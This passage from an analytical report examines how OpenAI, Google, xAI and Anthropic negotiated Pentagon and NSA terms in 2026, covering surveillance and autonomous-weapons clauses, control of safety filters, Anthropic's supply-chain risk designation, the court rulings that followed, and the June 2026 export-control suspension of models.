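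How much this matters depends on what the exclusion means. If it forbids only targeting Americans, it adds less to existing law but would be easier to check, because the search records the NSA already keeps would reveal many breaches. If it forbids using any data that might be an American's, the agency would need new checks at every point where data enters the model.

The government could make a stricter version easier to check without publishing the contract. It could copy the exclusion into the NSA's own procedures, so that the agency's auditors check for compliance and its inspector general treats a violation like any other. It could also let the inspector general report violations to a few cleared people at the company. An inspector could use Claude Gov's risk scores to decide which sessions to examine. The NSA might resist giving a private company a formal right to hear about its mistakes,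 but without some such arrangement, Anthropic would have to take the agency's word that it was following the exclusion.

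## How AI companies set terms for different agencies

OpenAI left the NSA out of its Pentagon agreement, which avoided the problem of checking what the agency does with its models. OpenAI and the Pentagon reached the agreement on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down. It lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". Google and xAI accepted much the same clause, but the three companies did not all give up the same limits on how their models are used.

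### What OpenAI accepted and what it added

The first version of the agreement added little to existing legal protections for Americans. It required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and the department's directives. It also barred the Pentagon from using the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". But records bought from a data broker might not count as private, and an agency with any internal rules could say that its monitoring was constrained. Axios pointed out that location, browsing and financial data from brokers would have been "up for grabs". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

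Sam Altman went back to Emil Michael to rework the contract, and OpenAI published two additional sentences on 2 March. The first bars using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the department says it understands this ban to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and to extend to "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". When Axios reported the change, the parties had agreed on the language but had not signed it.

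The new wording is an improvement because it covers purchased data and applies to the surveillance of one American as well as of millions. If an intelligence office bought several million Americans' phone records and had a model profile each person, it would be hard to call the surveillance unintentional. The wording is weaker if the office searches the same records for foreign agents and the model also reports on Americans, because the department could say that it did not intend to watch them. The first sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal.

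Oddly, the Pentagon agreed to mention purchased data only days after it had reportedly pressed Anthropic to drop a clause on bulk data. One explanation is that OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes", so the department could treat the addition as a description of the law rather than a veto for the company. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". But the department had also just broken with the only company whose model was running on its classified networks, and it could not easily do without OpenAI as a replacement.

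OpenAI's contract restricts autonomous weapons less than its public position does. The company lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines, but the contract forbids this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". For the remaining cases, OpenAI relies on running its models in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a reasonable argument for now, though a drone with a data link can in principle take instructions from a distant server. OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters, so it could block a use that the contract allows.

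OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the autonomous weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers only to law, regulation and policy in general, without a date. In June, NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary to update that directive. If the new version requires human control in fewer cases, OpenAI and the Pentagon could disagree about which version binds the Pentagon.

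### The exclusion of the intelligence agencies

OpenAI announced the exclusion of the NSA along with the new surveillance wording, but the exclusion doesn't appear in any contract text the company has published. OpenAI wrote that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use the service and that serving them "would require a new agreement". Altman said it would take "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract. The difference could matter because a modification can carry the existing terms over to the NSA, while a new agreement is negotiated from scratch. The Intercept (2026) complained of the company's "muddled messaging" that week.

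The exclusion applies to particular organisations rather than to intelligence work in general. The Pentagon's combatant commands, which run military operations, have large intelligence staffs but aren't intelligence agencies, so an officer at one of them could presumably give ChatGPT an NSA report. Other military offices can buy data about Americans. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* argues that anyone judging the agreement needs to know how the department could use OpenAI's technology with such data. Because the exclusion doesn't cover those offices as it does the NSA, any limit on that use has to come from the agreement's surveillance wording.

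No agreement between OpenAI and the NSA has become public since March. One could exist, because the NSA does not have to announce its classified contracts. In May, officials were still hoping for an agreement.

Two other OpenAI deals are relevant to the NSA, but neither is with the agency itself. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which shares its commander with the NSA, gave OpenAI a one-year agreement for "AI platform training" worth up to $3.5 million, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* (2025). That agreement predates the exclusion, and Cyber Command is a military command. Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026) reports that on 17 March 2026 OpenAI agreed to sell its models to defence and other government agencies through Amazon's cloud, for classified and unclassified work. Amazon also runs the intelligence agencies'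 main classified cloud, so the deal gave OpenAI a route to the NSA, but OpenAI would still need an agreement before the agency could use its models.

### Google and xAI

Google extended an existing Pentagon contract to classified networks on 27 April. The company confirmed the deal but did not publish its wording. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* quotes several clauses leaked to The Information. The department may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement also states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

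Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said that this phrase has no legal weight. It expresses Google's preference, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that "appropriate" oversight need not involve a person between the choice of a target and the order to fire. Another clause removes most of the remaining doubt by denying Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

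Google also promised to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. As Bullock reads the terms, if a filter stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove the obstacle. OpenAI kept the right to decide whether to adjust its own filters. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as calling Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. That seems right for the public clauses, but OpenAI chose which parts of its contract to publish, and Bullock warned that other parts might undermine its assurances.

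Google has kept some control over what it builds for the military. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. OpenAI took part only to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and xAI was the one frontier company to enter without such a restriction, Axios reported. A company can decline a project like this whatever its contract for the model allows. Google's withdrawal keeps its own engineers off the work, but it doesn't stop the Pentagon from giving Gemini to another contractor for the same purpose.

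xAI was the first of the three to accept the Pentagon's standard, and it told the department that it was content with "all lawful use" at any level of classification. It had signed a classified agreement by 23 February, before Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported. None of the text is public, so xAI may have asked for surveillance wording like OpenAI's, but nobody has reported that it did.

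| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Mass surveillance "not intended"; probably not binding | Unknown |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | "Not intended" without appropriate oversight; probably not binding | Unknown |
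| Control of safety filters | OpenAI | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Unknown |
| Pentagon's intelligence agencies | Excluded without a new agreement | Unknown | Unknown |
| Source of the wording | Excerpts OpenAI published | Leaked clauses | Officials and unnamed sources |

### The agreements of May 2026

The War Department's 1 May announcement now names the eight companies with agreements for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it had bought xAI. The first version named seven companies, as MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026) recorded, and the Pentagon later added Oracle.

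Only some of the eight companies are rivals to Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX train leading frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here mostly for their clouds, Nvidia for its chips, and Reflection is a start-up. A cloud company may give up little by accepting "lawful use", because it often has no strong view about what customers do with another company's model.

The announcement describes all eight companies' agreements as being for "lawful operational use". That doesn't prove the companies accepted identical terms, because the phrase covers both Google's agreement and OpenAI's, which includes surveillance wording and OpenAI's control of the filters. Oracle (2026) described its deal as being for "lawful use", without the word "operational". These phrases come from press releases and don't show which limits survived in the contracts.

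The announcement lists intelligence, "warfighting" and office work as the three areas of work for these agreements. It doesn't mention OpenAI's exclusion of the intelligence agencies. That exclusion is compatible with the list if the intelligence work takes place in the combatant commands, but the announcement doesn't show whether the NSA may use the models that Google or SpaceX supplies.

### What the released contracts show

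The contracts that The Intercept obtained in September are of limited help in this comparison. Most of the 400 pages concern the prototype deals of July 2025 and their later amendments, and the government blacked out much of the text. The contracts do show how closely the companies agreed to work with the military. Biddle reports that all four prototype agreements contain a provision for two-way information sharing.

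The only contract in the set that covers a model on classified networks is OpenAI's. It is dated 27 February, before the parties agreed on the new surveillance wording, so it can't show whether they signed the addition or whether the NSA's exclusion is binding. The best evidence available comes from OpenAI itself, whose spokesman told Biddle in September that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines.

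Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that the records cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits, since firms that now talk of red lines on autonomous weapons had agreed to build "autonomous systems" for the military. Her warning about the companies' public statements is fair, but "autonomous systems" is a vague term. In AI contracts, it can mean a program that files travel claims without supervision.

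The records also bear on whether OpenAI makes a separate model for the military. The disputed document uses the phrase "minimal refusal rates" to define "OpenAI Mission Models", which the company was to test and refine for national security work. Biddle also found a section heading about these models in the 27 February contract, but all the text under it was blacked out. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny only that the final contract contains the phrase about refusals, so it may still provide for special models described differently.

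### How one customer's terms reach another

The simplest way to set terms is to reuse those from an existing contract. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, and the White House wanted to use the NSA's contract as a template too. A template saves both sides time and gives the next supplier a precedent to cite. But it also makes different terms harder to justify, because a government lawyer who has agreed to one set of terms will want a reason to accept additional ones.

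Terms that become a template can also start in a setting where they hardly matter. By mid-February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Axios. One source said people there would mostly make PowerPoint slides a little faster. The Pentagon also wanted "all lawful use" on classified networks, where the same words could cover surveillance and targeting. A company that had accepted the terms for unclassified systems had to explain why it objected to them for classified ones.

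Each company's decisions also put pressure on its competitors. Officials hoped to use their deals with xAI and Google to pressure Anthropic, according to a New York Times report cited in The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s Pervy Racist Chatbot in Line to Be Used*. One official told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies. By the end of April, Google could tell its staff that other companies had also accepted the clause. It described itself as part of a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies in a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

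When a company trains one model for all its customers, the refusals it builds in for the public also apply to soldiers, and it can't remove them for soldiers without removing them for the public. Companies can avoid this by making a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov and OpenAI did with the custom ChatGPT it announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). They can also keep one model and change the filters around it for each customer. Google seems to have chosen this, since Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the company told Reuters it gives the Pentagon access to its "commercial models".

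A separate government version of a model lets a company set different limits for the public and the government, but not for each agency. Training such a model is expensive, so a company is unlikely to make one for the Pentagon and another for the NSA. If OpenAI built a model that seldom refused Pentagon requests and later sold it to the NSA, the model would refuse the NSA's requests just as seldom. A stricter limit for the NSA would have to come from the contract or the filters.

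Agencies can also get AI models through resellers. In 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's technology reached the Pentagon through both Palantir and the department's own $200 million pilot programme, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times article. A limit in only one of those contracts would not have covered people who used the model through the other. Similarly, to keep the NSA from using its models through Amazon, OpenAI needs either a contract that binds Amazon or a technical way to recognise who is using the model.

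In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for much of the federal government, proposed a clause that would have passed the government's terms through resellers to AI companies. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden conflicting commercial terms, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. Contractors would have had to impose the requirements on their own suppliers, including those that only license a model to them, as Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains.

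The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-employee company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to vouch for the AI firm whose model it uses, though it got the model by clicking "accept" on standard terms it can't negotiate. The AI firm would then have to accept the government's terms or lose the reseller's government business. GSA postponed the clause from the contract update it was preparing that spring to the next one, according to Hogan Lovells' *Comments on GSA's proposed AI clause due March 20, 2026*.

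Pressure from employees and customers can shift contract terms in an AI company's favour, as it did for OpenAI in March. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and Altman apologised for a deal that looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days, the contract had new wording on surveillance. Google's critics achieved much less. More than 600 employees had signed a letter against classified work by the day Google signed the contract, and about 1,000 had by early May. The company told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

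In 2018, by contrast, thousands of Google employees had forced the company out of Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs have since weakened tech workers and that the company closed many of the internal forums where they used to organise. Secrecy probably mattered too, since some of Google's employees didn't know there was a contract. OpenAI, however, had published its surveillance clause, so its critics could point to the words "private information" and ask about purchased data.

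### Does a second government buyer help the supplier?

In theory, selling to one agency should make it a little easier for an AI company to refuse another's terms. Suppose a company would lose $100 million a year by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but the NSA would pay it $30 million a year (an invented figure) on the company's own terms. Refusing would then cost the company $70 million a year instead of $100 million. The company could also point to the NSA as proof that a government agency can work within its limits.

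Anthropic's experience gives this little support. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that by late April, officials were working to give more of the government access to Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon was still using them. That same week, the Pentagon signed its more permissive deal with Google. After officials described the NSA's contract in May, the Pentagon kept replacing Claude, and there is no sign that it offered Anthropic better terms. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that an agency with no missiles has less to lose from Anthropic's limits.

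The two buyers are also less independent than two private customers, because both answer to the president. If the government bars a company from all its agencies, the company loses both the $30 million and the $100 million, unless someone senior makes an exception.

OpenAI's case is different because it left the NSA to a separate agreement, in which it can ask for whatever terms Anthropic reportedly got. This could give OpenAI more leverage with the NSA, but there is no evidence that it did so with the Pentagon, where the better surveillance wording followed a public outcry. So far, a second buyer seems to help a company mainly in negotiations with that buyer.

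### Does competition wear supplier limits away?

*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, says that Anthropic's original Pentagon contract had no "all lawful use" clause and that such explicit language is unusual in defence contracts. Less than a year later, xAI, OpenAI and Google had all accepted a version of the clause. Once the Pentagon had several suppliers, no single company could force it to choose between accepting that company's limits and having no frontier model.

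The limits varied from deal to deal rather than shrinking steadily. xAI signed first and, as far as anyone knows, asked for the fewest limits. OpenAI signed next and got more, then added to them in March. Google signed in April and apparently accepted less than OpenAI had, although OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms. If the Pentagon did make that offer, Google either didn't want OpenAI's terms or didn't press for them. The details seem to depend a good deal on a company's own priorities and on how much its staff and customers can hurt it.

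It's also hard to separate the effects of competition and fear. All three companies negotiated while the Pentagon was threatening or punishing Anthropic, and Nolan notes that Google could cite the legal and business risks of refusing. Measuring the effect of competition alone would require a company that refused the clause and lost only the contract, and none of these cases includes one.

Competition therefore seems to have helped the Pentagon remove suppliers' general right to object to lawful uses, though companies still have some room to negotiate over particular uses and who controls the filters. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that these terms could be hard to reverse, because contracts signed for today's models set a precedent for much more capable ones. The first test may come in 2027, when OpenAI's two-year prototype contract, which its classified agreement amended, is due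 to end.

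## What happens when one agency bars a supplier another depends on

Other AI companies took the Pentagon's threats seriously because Hegseth had acted on one of them. He designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and he and President Trump each issued an order that went beyond both. The four measures applied to different people, and a federal judge later blocked three of them. The fourth still applies to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

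### Two posts and two laws

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that his department would designate the company and that no business working with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have barred Amazon, which runs classified clouds for the government, from selling Claude even to civilian customers.

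The formal designations followed on 3 March. Hegseth made the first under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law that dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. The law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems, such as computers used to gather intelligence, command forces or operate weapons. To do so, he must find a risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system.

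Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, who oversees the NSA.

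Hegseth's department skipped some of this, according to the August ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael wrote three days after the posts. In letters to congressional committees, Hegseth asserted that nothing milder would work but did not discuss any alternative. The department conceded in court that it had made procedural errors. The official responsible for the NSA apparently contributed no analysis of his own, although the designation would affect the agency.

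Hegseth made the second designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The legal blog Notice & Comment describes this power as rarely used. Anthropic (2026) quoted the designation notice in its petition to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the notice, the designation covered all of the company's products that fell within the law's definitions, took effect immediately and would last until the Secretary changed or ended it in writing.

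A company that wants to challenge a designation under the 2018 act must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March, challenging this designation in Washington and the other measures in San Francisco. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the full determination under the 2018 act until ten days after suing.

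| Measure | Legal basis | Who had to obey | After the rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | None stated | Every federal agency | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Every company working with the US military | Blocked |
| Designation under § 3252 | 2010 law | The Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | Blocked |
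| Designation under § 4713 | 2018 act | The Pentagon and its contractors, for the department's information systems | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The supply-chain risk label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

### How the ban reaches contractors

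On 5 or 6 March (the two courts give different dates), the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by the start of September. He also had them taken off the lists and online marketplaces the department uses to buy technology. The ban applied to all contracts with defense companies, and officials were to write it into both current and future ones.

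In court, the Justice Department described the § 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth's post had. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers said it would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. Contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, and their programmers could even use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a military system. The lawyers said the Pentagon could forbid that too, but would need some other authority to do so.

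For example, a company building missile-tracking software could let its engineers write code with Claude but could not build Claude into the finished product with Anthropic as its subcontractor.

But those assurances concerned the designation that Judge Rita Lin has since struck down. The surviving designation was made under a different law, and contractors can't be sure the government would read it as narrowly. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

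That advice makes commercial sense even for a company the ban barely affects. Suppose a firm sells the same document-analysis tool to the Army, the CIA and a bank. It has to remove Claude only from the Army's version, but then it must test and maintain two products and satisfy the Army that the two never mix. Dropping Claude for all three customers may be cheaper, but the CIA and the bank would then lose a model they were still allowed to use.

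### How the NSA could keep its access

The CIA's legal position was simpler. Lin noted that § 3252 does not let the Secretary of Defense bar other agencies from using a supplier, so the main obstacle for the CIA was Trump's order, which she suspended on 26 March.

The NSA couldn't avoid the ban that way, because it is part of Hegseth's department and the 2010 law was designed to protect the kind of computers it uses. The government hasn't published a legal basis for the agency's use of Mythos, but there are a few possibilities.

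The simplest solution is an exception. Both laws let the Secretary exclude a supplier, and he can choose not to use that power in full. Under his notice, he could also change the § 4713 designation in writing. If he did so after Susie Wiles authorised the NSA's continued use, nobody has released the document. Her authorisation presumably had the president's backing, but the notice allows only the Secretary to change the designation.

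If the NSA's first copy of Mythos was free, the agency might also have argued that neither designation applied, because both are procurement measures. Anthropic gave government partners early access to the model, and Lin mentions that the company put resources into securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers". This argument would not have worked for a paid contract like the one officials described in May. It also would not have exempted the agency from the order to remove Anthropic's products, although that order allowed 180 days.

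Whatever its legal basis, the exception is awkward for the Pentagon because Hegseth had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. If the NSA can use Anthropic's most powerful model safely by taking certain precautions, those precautions look like a less intrusive measure.

The department can reasonably answer that the NSA has specialists who can isolate and test a model, and that a program that looks for software flaws can fail without getting anyone killed, unlike one that helps run a missile battery. That argument supports restricting particular uses, but Hegseth's designation covered every part of the department, including offices that would have used Claude to write memos.

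### What Judge Lin decided

Lin ruled on 27 August on the two posts and the § 3252 designation. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Because she found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, the government had to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet.

She held that it had not. The department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The punishment came the day after Amodei publicly refused, while Michael was still trying to close a deal by email. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether it would be unconstitutional to cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

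Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a warning and a chance to respond. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about a firm the government had listed as a "Chinese military company". The chance to respond matters because Anthropic could have answered the main fear in Michael's memorandum within days by explaining that it had no access to the deployed model.

She held that Congress wrote the statute out of concern about covert sabotage, which is quite different from a supplier openly insisting on a contract term and offering to help the customer leave. The government didn't defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and some of its claims against agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim steps.

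MeriTalk reported that the ruling permanently blocked the measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Anthropic can therefore compete for government work.

Lin discussed the NSA only briefly. She cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and observed that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. She treated the collaboration as evidence about the government's motives and did not decide whether the NSA's use was lawful.

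Her inference is strong for the government as a whole but weaker for Defense Secretary Hegseth. The White House's willingness to work with Anthropic in April doesn't show what he believed in March, since another part of the government may have disagreed with him.

### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The D.C. Circuit considered only the § 4713 designation, which was made under the 2018 act. In April, it refused to suspend that designation while the case went on, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war. The § 4713 designation therefore stayed in force while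 Lin's injunction suspended the other one.

Whitford (2026) reported that the judges asked both sides difficult questions at the hearing in May, though Judge Karen Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach".

The panel upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that the continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Reuters reported that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Henderson dissented; Clearinghouse's summary suggests that she disagreed about the act's definition of a supply-chain risk,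 and presumably she thought Anthropic fell outside it.

Katsas's remark seems to conflict with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model. But his phrase "overly constrained" suggests a different danger, that a model might refuse an order because of how Anthropic trained it. The government had made a similar argument in Lin's court. If Katsas meant that danger, the two courts may not disagree much about the technology.

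Lin and the D.C. Circuit seem to disagree mainly about intent. Lin looked for reason to think Anthropic would deliberately sabotage its product and found none. Anthropic complained in its rehearing request that the D.C. Circuit's approach gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

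That is a partisan description, but the worry behind it is sound. Almost any complicated product might fail at a bad moment, and if that possibility is enough, the Secretary could designate most of his software suppliers. The majority's best reply is that judges are poorly placed to decide which of those risks the military should accept, particularly during a war. That is a good reason to let the Pentagon choose its own software, but a weaker one for letting it apply a label created for saboteurs.

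The D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth was allowed to exclude Anthropic but didn't order him to, so the ruling doesn't make the NSA's use of Mythos unlawful. Reuters' account of the decision doesn't mention the NSA.

The designation bears on one sense of "looser", how many supplier limits the Pentagon and the NSA will each accept. It doesn't change what either may legally do with a model. The ruling makes it riskier for suppliers to insist on limits, because the majority found it reasonable to designate Anthropic after the company refused to give up two of them. One, on surveillance of Americans, resembles the term the NSA was reportedly ready to sign.

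### How the rulings fit together

The two courts reached opposite results without formally contradicting each other, because they ruled on different orders. A week after Lin's decision, the government had told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

Lin's ruling had little practical effect inside the Pentagon. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the surviving designation lets the department keep removing Claude and bar it from defense work. The ruling matters much more to civilian agencies, which no longer face a presidential ban, and to contractors that want to use Claude for non-military work.

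The outcomes of both cases could still change. The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After her final decision, another appeal was expected, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the panel's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are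 weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the full court could reverse this panel too.

Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can decline to buy from it. But the company would no longer carry the label, so contractors would have less reason to avoid it.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Michael had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might switch off its software when the military needed it. Parts of the NSA did lose access to an Anthropic model in June, but the cause was a US government order.

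On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the next day that officials had ordered the company to limit foreigners' access to the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic had suspended both. Defense One reported on 24 June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5. The models came back on 1 July.

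Some teams at the NSA lost access even though the order was about foreigners. Anthropic may have been unable to separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, and suspended everyone to be safe. Other NSA teams may have kept access because Anthropic can't withdraw a copy already running inside a classified network. The teams that lost it were probably using Mythos 5 as a service on computers run by Anthropic or a cloud company. These explanations are guesses, since neither the agency nor the company has said what happened.

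The order came a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, which tells agencies to make sure no company can cut off a system US forces depend on. A rule aimed at suppliers could not have prevented this interruption, because the supplier was obeying the government.

The episode partly supports the Pentagon's wider concern about dependence. A team that uses a model on someone else's computers can lose it overnight, whoever gives the order. A second supplier or a copy on the agency's own network would have reduced the harm. Designating Anthropic would not have prevented the loss, and the designation made the NSA's position more precarious by leaving the agency dependent on an exception.

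### What the split cost

Civilian agencies that were not party to the argument about weapons and surveillance had to change direction at least twice. Within a week of Trump's post, the Office of Personnel Management had blocked Claude, the Department of Homeland Security had ordered firewalls against Anthropic's tools, and the nuclear weapons agency had issued stop-work orders. The State Department told staff in an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

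A month later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* barred the agencies from enforcing the ban. In April, news outlets reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies start using Mythos. But in June, agency technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to get or use the model, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

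The injunction had lifted the ban, but agencies still didn't know whether buying from Anthropic would annoy the president, who had written that the government would "not do business with them again". A cautious official would wait for written instructions, and until they came, the agency couldn't check its networks with a tool that the NSA was using to find flaws in its own.

The Pentagon had replaced Claude in nearly all its classified military systems by August, according to its officials. It has not published the cost, which would include new licences, the security tests and evaluations that each new model needs, and rebuilding software around it. Michael also said in a court declaration that the department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or accidental intrusions. The government did not tell Lin that the audit had found anything.

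The NSA avoided most of this, but it relies on a permission that the White House could withdraw. That is a poor basis for a long project, especially one for which Anthropic's engineers are reportedly adapting the model on site.

The dispute hurt contractors that had no part in it. Trade associations told Lin that companies had lost contracts and frozen partnerships, and faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance". Some had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon work. Outside defense, one of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The associations' members feared similar treatment from the government. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

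Anthropic heard from more than 100 worried business customers. It estimated that, if all the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The company presented these figures in a lawsuit, where it had a strong incentive to show serious harm. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave that little weight because her injunction had already lifted most of the pressure by then. Her reasoning is fair, but it also means that the cost of the full ban is unknown.

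Senior officials still disagreed about Anthropic in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had imposed the June export controls, told Axios that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic". A day later, Michael posted that the company was still a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and the defense industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Lin had struck down one of the two designations the week before, but the other was still in force, so Michael was legally correct. When Anthropic asked for its rehearing in October, the Pentagon declined to comment.

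## Rules meant to cover every national security user

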